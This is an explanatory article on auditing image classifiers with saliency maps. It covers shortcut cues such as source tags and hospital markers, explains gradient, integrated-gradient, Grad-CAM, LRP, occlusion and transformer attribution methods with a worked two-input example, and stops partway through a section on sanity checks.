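# Auditing which image regions deep vision models rely on, using saliency methods

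## What a saliency audit asks

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to a trained model's output. Many authors call it an "attribution map" or "heatmap". Auditors compute these maps for deep neural networks that classify images, to find out whether a network relies on the object or tissue it should use or on something else in the picture, such as a text tag, a hospital's marker or the background. Much of the published work concerns medical images. "Saliency" can also refer to predicting where people look in a picture, which is a different subject.

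In a well-known study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. One was a deep network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that gathers statistics about small patches of the image and feeds them to a linear rule. The two were about equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest, with an average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model, but their saliency maps were very different. For one horse picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's scores were concentrated in the lower left corner, over a line of text giving the photograph's source.

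About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model stopped classifying it as a horse. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's output from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag barely changed the deep network's output, but that network had learned to use a plain blue border as a sign of an aeroplane. Many aeroplane pictures had this border because the researchers had padded the photographs to make them square.

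### Why the test score cannot show it

Benchmark makers usually split one pool of images into training and test sets. A tag that appears with horses in the training set then also appears with horses in the test set, so a model that detects the tag scores as well on those pictures as one that detects the animal. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 web article, demonstrates this with two classifiers of cats and dogs, one of them trained on cat pictures that all had a watermark in the corner. The two models make nearly the same predictions on 50 test images with the same watermarks. On images without watermarks, the model trained on watermarked cats almost always predicts "dog".

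Hospital data can produce the same effect without anyone planting it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Within a single hospital, where that ranking can't separate patients, the network's AUC was 0.805 for one hospital and 0.733 for the other.

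The Indiana set had only 39 positive cases, so the drop is a rough estimate. A further experiment by Zech and colleagues makes the cause clearer. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate the same but varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, it scored 0.899 on the pooled set and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital a stronger predictor of pneumonia therefore raised the network's score on patients from the hospitals it was trained on and lowered its score on patients from elsewhere.

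Testing at a new hospital is therefore worthwhile, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) concluded in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that even external testing is insufficient to ensure that a system relies on the pathology. For example, doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a model that detects the tube may do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that a fall in accuracy does not show where in the image its cause lies. Saliency maps are meant to show this.

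### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the model as an array of numbers, height by width by three colour channels, with each entry between 0 and 255 in the common 8-bit format. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) builds such arrays by hand. A deep network passes the array through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives a score s_c for each class c. The standard formula for the probability of class c is exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all classes k. Training adjusts the weights, nearly seven million of them in the pneumonia network, until the correct labels get high probabilities on the training images. The network can learn to rely on any pattern that helps raise those probabilities, whether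 it is a horse or a line of text.

The gradient of a class score is a list of numbers, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. If the gradient at an input value is 0.02, raising that value by one unit raises the score by about 0.02. For a small change d to the whole image, the score changes by roughly the sum of g_i × d_i, where g_i is the gradient at input i. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, which has 150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 colour image. Covering one patch at a time and measuring the score requires a separate run of the model for each patch. But the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and cutting out a tag is a large change, so the gradient's estimate can differ from the actual change in score.

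Two families of network dominate image classification. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each early feature depends on a small neighbourhood. The features stay arranged in a grid that gets coarser with depth. In the pneumonia network, the last grid had 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, or one cell for each 32-pixel square. A map read off that grid is blurry, and each cell can also respond to things well outside its square. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and at each layer uses an operation called attention to let every patch draw information from every other. After a few layers, the features stored at one patch may describe something on the far side of the image, so it is riskier to assume that the evidence is located at that patch. Gradients with respect to the input pixels can be computed for both families.

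### Encoding, highlighting and reliance

A cue is anything in an image that a model can use to predict the label. Some cues are localised, like a tag in a corner, and others are diffuse, like blur or a scanner's noise. An artefact is a visible thing in the image that is not part of the subject, such as ink, a tube or a text tag. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Calling a cue a shortcut is therefore a judgement about the world as well as the model, and it is not always easy to make. For example, the Fisher vector model also used the wooden hurdles of show-jumping as evidence of horses, and a patient's age can be a legitimate guide to disease. A model relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes the model's output.

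Reliance is what an auditor wants to establish. Two weaker claims often stand in for it.

One claim is that the model encodes an attribute, meaning that the attribute can be read from the numbers its inner layers compute. Researchers usually check this by freezing the model and training a small classifier on those numbers. A positive result shows that the information is present, but the final score may not depend on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, found that the amount encoded is a poor measure of how much a model uses it. Accounts of the pneumonia study show how easily the claims are confused. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the National Institutes of Health images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review article,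 attributes that near-perfect recognition to the pneumonia model itself. But the figure shows only that X-rays contain information that identifies their hospital. The evidence that the pneumonia models used this information comes from the cohorts with altered disease rates.

The other weaker claim is that a map highlights a region. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built a case where highlighting misleads. Each image showed one or two crosses, and the label was the number of crosses. A small box appeared in one bottom corner for one class and in the other bottom corner for the other class, and these positions were swapped in the test images. An ordinary network learned to use the box and scored an AUC of 0 on the swapped images. They then trained another network on images in which they had shuffled all the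 pixels except those around the crosses, so it could not learn the box. This network still performed well on the swapped images. The box may have changed its score slightly but did not decide the class, yet the network's maps still highlighted the box. The researchers think this is probably because filters learned from the unshuffled area also respond to similar features outside it.

A saliency map can also give a score of zero to a feature that the output is sensitive to. Several popular methods are complete, meaning that a map's scores add up to the change in output between the image and some reference input, such as an all-black picture. Suppose a model takes a single number x and outputs sin(2πx), the reference is 0 and the actual input is 1. The output is zero at both points, so the input gets a score of zero, even though the output rises steeply as x increases from 1. Bilodeau, Jaques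 and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of complete methods and for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a score of zero does not in general mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

A saliency map can highlight the right region without showing which property of that region matters to the model. One of Google PAIR's models separates its classes by the colour of the animal, and its maps highlight the face and body, as a careful reader would hope. Maps can also fail to show that a model relies on something being absent. A model trained on data in which half of the cat pictures had watermarks mistook many unmarked cats for dogs, but very few of its maps highlighted the empty corner where the watermark would have been.

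### One image or a whole dataset

A saliency map explains one output for one image. Reading maps one at a time is slow, and the choice of examples can bias the conclusion. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed the blue-border fault when they inspected maps from all twenty classes by hand, and found it only after a clustering program grouped the maps by similarity.

Summaries over a dataset can hide the evidence a network uses in individual images. In PASCAL VOC, the deep network used the wheelhouse as evidence for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. Averaging all the ship maps produces a bright patch in the centre of the frame, which corresponds to none of these parts. A shortcut present in a fifth of the images can also fade from an average. An auditor therefore has to decide early whether the suspected cue stays in one place, moves about, or appears only in some images.

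### Three questions an auditor may bring

*Does the model use this known artefact?* The auditor needs images that contain the artefact and a way to locate it, usually a mask marking its pixels. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) used a second network to draw such masks for ink on skin photographs, which made it possible to measure the saliency on ink across a validation set. To check whether high saliency on the artefact goes with errors, the auditor also needs class labels. If the artefact can be cut out or pasted in convincingly, the auditor can instead edit the images and run the model again, which is often a better test than a saliency map and requires access only to the model's outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this sort of repeated querying once the question is precise enough. A map then serves mainly as a quick screen before the direct test.

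*Does it use something nobody has thought of?* No one can draw a mask for an unknown cue or edit it out of an image, so saliency maps are more useful here. The auditor needs a large set of images, sorted by class if possible, and enough access to the model to compute a map for each. The auditor doesn't need labels for the cue, but a person still has to look at the recurring patterns and recognise what they are. This works for a source tag but may fail for sex in a brain scan, which networks can detect and clinicians generally cannot.

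*Do these two models use different things?* The auditor runs the same images through both models and puts the maps on a common scale before comparing them. The choice of the second model determines what a difference means. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the audited model with a reference model, trained for the same task on data balanced for the suspected attribute, and an attribute model, trained to predict that attribute. If the audited model's maps resemble the attribute model's in ways the reference model does not account for, they treat this as correlational evidence of a shortcut. Their method needs no masks, but it requires an attribute label for every training image, enough data to balance, and the means to train two more networks, and it can only examine an attribute that someone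 already suspects.

An outside auditor's access to the model often determines which of these questions they can investigate. If a service returns only class scores, the auditor can still cover, cut and paste parts of images. Gradient maps require the model's weights, or an owner willing to run the computation. Some owners release only embeddings, the list of numbers a network computes for each image near its final layer. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected twenty methods for detecting shortcuts and found that thirteen could run on embeddings alone. The other seven needed gradients, inner activations, hand-picked examples of a concept or the training of further models. With embeddings, an auditor can test whether a model encodes a patient's sex or age, but without the network that produced them, the auditor can't tell where in the image that information came from.

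## Computing a saliency map for one image

Two saliency methods can highlight different regions of the same image for the same model, even when both run correctly, because they measure different things. A model with only two inputs is enough to show this. Let x1 be the strength of the object in a picture and x2 the strength of a tag in its corner, and let the model's score be

f(x1, x2) = [1 − ReLU(1 − x1)] + 0.5 × x2

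where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term in brackets comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It rises with x1 until x1 reaches 1, and then stays at 1. Suppose the image has x1 = 2 and x2 = 1. The score is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a blank image, with both inputs at zero, scores 0.

### Gradients and saturation

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score, which gives the effect of a slight change to each pixel. A colour pixel has three gradient values, one per channel, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the largest of the three in absolute value:

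M(pixel) = max over channels c of |∂f/∂x_c|

In the two-input model, the gradient is 0.5 for the tag and 0 for the object, because the bracketed term is flat around x1 = 2. An auditor who had only this map would conclude that only the tag matters, even though the object supplies two thirds of the score. Researchers call this saturation. A saturated feature has a large effect overall, but small changes to it barely change the score because the image already contains more of it than the model needs. Saturation can hide a shortcut just as easily. If the tag had been the saturated input, its gradient would have been zero and the auditor would have missed it.

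A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value, x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the two-input model it gives 0 and 0.5 again, because a gradient of zero multiplied by 2 is still zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that edges in the photograph show up in the map even where the gradient has none, and that a pixel with value 0 never shows up. If black is 0, the map leaves a black ball on a white background dark, however much the model relies on the ball, and it would do the same to black ink on skin.

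Gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues took one image, shifted it gradually by an amount of noise too small to see, and plotted the gradient at a single pixel along the way. The model classified every version correctly, but the gradient swung sharply. They suspect that much of the speckle comes from such meaningless local variation, although they allow that a network might really use scattered pixels. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n noisy copies of the image and averages the gradient maps:

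SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) × sum over copies of ∂f/∂x_i at (x + noise)

Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, as long as the averaged values keep their signs. Taking absolute values first breaks this equality.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough to move some copies into the region where the model's output still changes. If x1 can range from 0 to 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, a fifth of that range, about 0.6% of the copies fall below x1 = 1. The object's averaged gradient is then about 0.006, compared with 0.5 for the tag.

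Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by discarding negative values at every ReLU, which keeps only features that increase the class score. The resulting maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of that score.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients gets round the flat stretch by collecting gradients along a route that crosses the slope. The auditor picks a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line from it to the real image x:

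IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα, for α from 0 to 1

The image changes from the reference at α = 0 to the real image at α = 1. The result measures how much each pixel contributed to the change in score between the two.

In the two-input model with a zero reference, the object's strength along the line is 2α. Its gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the object a score of 1. The tag's gradient is 0.5 along the whole line and its distance is 1, so its score is 0.5.

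These two scores add up to 1.5, as completeness requires:

sum over i of A_i = f(x) − f(x′)

Here A_i is the score the method gives to input i. Integrated gradients always has this property. To prove it, let g(α) be the model's output at point α on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum over pixels of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the sum term by term gives the sum of the IG scores, so the two are equal.

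*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the scores' size and sign. An auditor can say that the tag accounts for 0.5 of the 1.5 points, or a third. A plain gradient map doesn't support such a statement because its values are rates of change. But completeness fixes only the total, so any other smooth route from the same reference also gives scores with the right sum, and may divide it differently between the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single route that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

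Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′). They advise checking this and adding points if the two values disagree. A related method, XRAI, splits the image into segments and divides the sum of the integrated gradients in each segment by its area, which gives a map of regions that is easier to read.

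### Maps from inner layers

Selvaraju and colleagues' method, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), starts from the grid of features in a CNN's last convolutional layer. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature k in the cell at row i and column j. The method first gives each feature a weight, the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature averaged over all Z cells. It then adds up the weighted features in each cell and removes negative totals:

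w_k = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂f/∂A^k_ij

map_ij = ReLU( sum over k of w_k × A^k_ij )

The map shows where the features that favour the class are active. Software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail. On a 7 by 7 grid, a tag 20 pixels wide appears as one or two bright cells at best. The method is not complete, since the scores have no fixed total and the final ReLU discards evidence against the class.

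Averaging the gradient over cells can also mislead. Suppose a feature is active in the centre and in one corner, and later layers add the central value to the score but subtract the corner value. If the two gradients are equal and opposite, they cancel, so the feature's weight is zero and neither place appears on the map. HiResCAM, a later variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell's feature value by that cell's own gradient. Grad-CAM++, another variant, replaces the plain average with a weighted one that uses second and third derivatives, so that several objects of one class can all show up.

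Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output and divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn. At the output, the relevance R equals the score itself. Each neuron j then passes its relevance down in proportion to what each of its inputs i contributed, z_ij = x_i × w_ij:

R_i = sum over j of [z_ij / (sum over i′ of z_i′j)] × R_j

A neuron with relevance 6 and contributions of 2 and 1 passes down 4 and 2. With contributions of 3 and −2, which add up to only 1, it passes down 18 and −12. The ε-rule prevents such large values by adding a small constant to the denominator. The γ-rule favours positive contributions instead. Users often apply different rules at different depths. The method takes about as much computation as one backward pass and can assign relevance to individual pixels.

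LRP is complete by design because each layer passes on the total it received. But its map depends on how the network is written, even when the output is the same. The two-input model computes its bracketed term as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1), which equals ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − 1) when x1 is zero or more. Applied to the first version, the formula above gives 0 to the object and 1.5 to the tag, because the constant 1 is not an input and its share goes to the tag. Applied to the second, it gives 1 to the object and 0.5 to the tag. If the formula also assigns shares to the constants, the object gets 0 in both versions.

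Sundararajan and colleagues made the general point with another pair of equivalent networks. LRP and its relative DeepLIFT each gave different maps for the two networks. Gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so they give the same map for equivalent networks. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's value with its value on the reference input. On the first version of the two-input model, it gives 1 and 0.5.

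### Covering parts of the image

In occlusion, the auditor covers one patch, runs the model again and records the drop in the score:

score(patch) = f(x) − f(x with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion for CNNs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It measures the effect of removing one patch and leaving the rest of the image unchanged, which is close to what reliance means. In the two-input model, setting the object to zero lowers the score by 1, and setting the tag to zero lowers it by 0.5. Saturation doesn't hide the object's effect here, because covering the object changes the input enough to move it out of the range where the score is flat.

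A 224-pixel image takes 196 model runs with non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and 729 if the patch slides in steps of 8 pixels. Smaller patches can also make the map worse. When Google PAIR used a finer grid on the model trained with watermarked cats, the map no longer highlighted the corner, because covering one small box left enough of the watermark visible for the model to use.

Occlusion is not complete, because its scores don't always add up to the model's output. If a model responds to the stronger of two tags, f = max(x1, x2), and both tags are 1, covering either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score 0. If the model instead needs both inputs, f = x1 × x2, covering either one reduces the output to 0, so each scores 1 and the total is twice the output. The scores do add up in the earlier example, where the two inputs act separately.

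RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in *RISE* (2018), covers many places at once. It draws thousands of coarse random grids of covered and uncovered cells, enlarges each to the size of the image, shifts it slightly at random, and runs the model on the masked image. With M_i = 1 where a mask keeps pixel i and 0 where it covers it, the score is

a_i = average of [f(masked image) × M_i] / average of M_i

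*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of removal-based methods, shows that the RISE score for pixel i is the average output over the masks that keep that pixel, ignoring the soft edges that enlarging creates. In the two-input model with four equally likely masks, the object scores (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25 and the tag (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. An input with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over all the masks, so only differences between pixels' scores are informative, and the scores are not complete. In the example with two redundant tags, each tag scores 1 against the same background of 0.75, so RISE detects both tags, which occlusion misses.

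LIME also covers random combinations of regions, usually patches of similar colour. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which regions are visible, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are based on uncovering the regions of a fully covered image one at a time. A region's score is the average change in output when it is uncovered, over all possible orders. The changes in any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the scores are complete, and each redundant tag gets 0.5. An exact calculation for d regions needs 2^d runs, which is rarely possible beyond about twenty regions, so the SHAP family of methods relies on sampling or other approximations.

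All these methods feed the model images unlike its training images, such as a chest image with a grey square covering part of it. Part of the change in output may be due to the square itself rather than to the missing content. Some researchers fill the gap with content from an image generator instead, which looks more natural but makes the map depend partly on what the generator produces.

### Vision transformers

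Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE work unchanged on vision transformers. Grad-CAM needs an adjustment for the many transformers that classify an image from a single vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. In these models, the patch features leaving the last block don't affect the score, so their gradient is zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which compared thirteen methods on eight networks, instead used the features entering that block and arranged them in a grid.

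Attention rollout uses the attention weights directly. Let A_L be the table of weights in layer L, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. Each patch also carries its own features forward unchanged, which the method represents with the identity matrix I:

R_L = ½ × (A_L + I) × R_(L−1), starting from R_0 = I

The class token's row of the final table is the map. It estimates how much of each patch could have reached the class token. Computing it takes one forward pass, and its resolution is that of the patches. But the formula doesn't include a class score, so the map is the same whether the auditor asks about "horse" or "car". Each row adds up to 1, so the method isn't complete either. Attention weights also leave out the content each patch passes on, which may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

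AttnLRP extends LRP to attention. An attention layer multiplies the weights A by vectors V that hold the patches' content, and AttnLRP gives half of the incoming relevance to each factor. The weights come from raw scores Z through a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into proportions. For one row, the relevance passes to the raw scores by a linear approximation:

R(Z_j) = Z_j × sum over k of (∂A_k/∂Z_j) × R(A_k)/A_k

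The raw scores are also products of two sets of vectors, so the half-and-half rule applies again. The multiplication steps preserve the total relevance, but the softmax step generally does not. For example, if all the raw scores in a row are equal, the relevance that the softmax step passes on adds up to zero. AttnLRP is therefore only partly complete. Both AttnLRP and rollout also depend on a class token that attends to the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues could apply them to only one of their seven transformers because the other six have no such token.

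Several methods from 2026 address other weaknesses. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. For each patch, their BiCAM method multiplies the attention that the class token pays to the patch by a second number, which says whether the patch's content pushes the class score up or down:

score(patch) = sum over layers and heads of a × (v · w)

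Here a is the attention, v is the vector that the patch passes on, and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to what the class token receives. BiCAM keeps negative values throughout. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" has the opposite signs. An auditor could use such a map to look for a tag that counts against a diagnosis, which Grad-CAM would hide. Su and Luo caution that a negative score describes the effect of a tiny change and does not prove that removing the patch would raise the class score.

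*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses the grid patterns and speckle that patches and attention leave in pixel-level maps. Leaving aside constants, it writes each layer as F(x) = a(x) × x, where the factor a(x) depends on the input x. The gradient is then a(x) + a′(x) × x, and the second term can be much larger than the first. If a(x) = 1 + 0.01 × sin(1000x), the factor stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the second term swings between about −10 and 10. DAVE drops the second term, repeats the calculation on slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image, then realigns the resulting maps and averages them. Patterns fixed to the patch grid fade because they do not move with the picture. Finally, DAVE multiplies the result by the image. The dropped term includes a pixel's effect on where the model attends, so DAVE may underrate a tag that works mainly by redirecting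 attention, though the averaging recovers some of this effect.

A third approach trains a second network, an explainer, to draw the maps. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train an explainer to rank pixels so that the classifier's output falls quickly when the top pixels are removed and rises quickly when they are restored. After training, it produces a pixel-level map in one forward pass. Training depends only on the order of the pixels, so the scores have no units and completeness doesn't apply. The auditor must also train a new explainer for every model and check whether the explainer is right.

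### Cost and resolution

Nishankar and colleagues measured the average times below on one graphics processor, for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column gives the scores for the object and the tag in the two-input model.

| Method | Runs of the model | Finest detail | Complete? | Time per map | Object, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | no | 32 ms | 0, 0.5 |
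| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | only in special cases, such as linear models | 22 ms | 0, 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each | pixel | no | 21 ms | 0.006, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | pixel | yes | 480 ms | 1, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | grid cell | no | 27 ms | – |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | yes, if constants are handled suitably | – | depends on how the network is written |
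| Occlusion | 1 forward per patch | patch | no | 11,011 ms | 1, 0.5 |
| RISE | thousands forward | blurred mask cell | no | 670 ms | 1.25, 1 |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | patch | no | 41 ms | – |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | partly | 57 ms | – |

The shorter times are only a rough guide. SmoothGrad computes many gradients, so it cannot really take less computation than a single gradient, and times of a few dozen milliseconds probably reflect software overheads and how the program batches its work. The larger gaps matter more, since at these speeds occlusion maps for 10,000 images would take about 31 hours and Grad-CAM maps under five minutes.

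### Choices that change the map

For every method, the auditor has to choose one number to explain, usually the class score before the softmax. Simonyan and colleagues maximised this score rather than the probability when they generated images to represent a class, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Probabilities also saturate, which shrinks their gradients. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p × (1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the scores. At p = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001, so the images on which a model is most confident give the faintest maps.

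For a misclassified image, the auditor can explain the predicted class, to find what led to the error, or the true class, to find what evidence the model had for it. A map of one class score can mislead about the decision. If a tag adds 2 points to both "horse" and "car", it stands out in the map for "horse" but has no effect on the choice between them. Explaining the difference, f_horse − f_car, removes the tag from the map. For signed gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, the map of the difference equals the difference of the two maps. This equality fails if the method takes absolute values or removes negatives. Smilkov and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before subtracting, which makes a cat and a dog in one picture easier to tell apart but loses the original units.

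The reference input defines what it means for a feature to be absent. If the reference for the two-input model has the object at 1 instead of 0, the bracketed term is flat from 1 to 2, so integrated gradients gives the object 0 and the tag 0.5, which add up to the new difference of 0.5. Sarpong and Commey give an example with an interaction, f = x1 × x2 at the point (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half, and with (1, 0), the first gets nothing and the second gets everything. Both attributions are correct relative to their references.

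Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. A low score isn't enough, since a picture of a microscope with a carefully designed disturbance can also score zero for "elephant" and would leave its own traces in the map. Black is a poor choice when the suspected cue is black, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the image and the reference, x_i − x′_i, which is then zero. A blurred copy of the image or the average training image partly avoids this problem. Expected gradients averages the results over many training images used as references. Auditors should also check which colour zero represents in their software, because many programs subtract the average colour before the image reaches the network, so an array of zeros represents a shade of grey.

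If the auditor can remove the tag convincingly, the edited image can serve as the reference. Every pixel outside the edited area then gets a score of zero, and the remaining scores add up to the effect of removing the tag.

For methods that use a model's inner layers, earlier layers give a finer grid, but their features represent edges and textures more than objects. BiCAM adds up only the last eight of twelve layers because Su and Luo found that maps including the first four matched the objects less closely.

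Keeping or dropping the signs of the values also changes the map. Smilkov and colleagues found absolute values clearer on everyday photographs, where a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. Positive values were more informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Absolute values show that a region matters but not in which direction, and they don't preserve completeness. Signed values can cancel when summed over a region. In an eye scan that Sundararajan and colleagues examined for diabetic damage, the edges of the lesions had positive scores and their interiors negative ones, so a lesion's scores could sum to nearly zero even though the model used it.

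SmoothGrad adds two more settings, the noise level and the number of noisy copies. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies, but the best noise level varied from image to image. Noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these values and puts their share as high as 12.62%.

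### Models that answer in text

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is no single class score, so the auditor explains the log-probability of a chosen word or of the whole response. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to captions in this way. This is harder when a model writes out its reasoning first, as current models often do, because a patch may affect the answer indirectly by changing an earlier word.

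Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, build a table W of the direct contribution of every token, including image patches, to every later one. They then add up all the indirect routes:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

Here W² covers routes through one intermediate token, W³ covers routes through two, and γ sets the weight given to longer routes. In one example, the important evidence was an officer's cap. Using direct contributions alone ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranked it second.

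Patches also tend to rank below words when a method scores the two together. When a model correctly counted two dogs, two existing methods put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens, many of which were punctuation and answer letters. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by blanking out the image, then the prompt, then both, and measuring how far the probability of the response falls each time. They use these drops to rescale the image scores. An auditor who wants to know only which part of the picture mattered can avoid the problem by ranking the patches among themselves.

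## Checking that a map reflects the model

Saliency software returns a map for any network it can run, including one with random weights. An auditor therefore needs evidence of a method's faithfulness, the degree to which its maps reflect what the model uses, before relying on it. Nobody has a list of the pixels a deep network uses, so most checks are indirect.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

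In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in which the map should change. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show. If a method's maps look the same for either of these altered networks as for the properly trained one, they can't show what the properly trained network learned.

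Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a CNN trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and the same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. The researchers suspected that convolutions caused this. In a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same all over a plain surface but different along an edge, so edges tend to stand out even when the filter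 is random.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the maps kept the signs of their values. When the maps showed absolute values, the bird in a test photograph was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had their weights randomised. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the black background of a handwritten digit stays at zero whatever the weights are. The digit's shape therefore survives while the signs inside it become random. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that leaving the multiplier out of integrated gradients roughly halved the similarity between maps before and after randomisation. They advise auditors to compute the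 map with and without the multiplier to see how much of its structure comes from the photograph.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could produce a failure by itself. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. An untrained network may already respond to it, since there is nothing else to respond to, and a correct map of the trained network highlights it too. The two maps then agree even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the task determines both the trained model and the test images, which confounds the comparison. Their corrected measure for an image x averages over the tasks t that the image could belong to:

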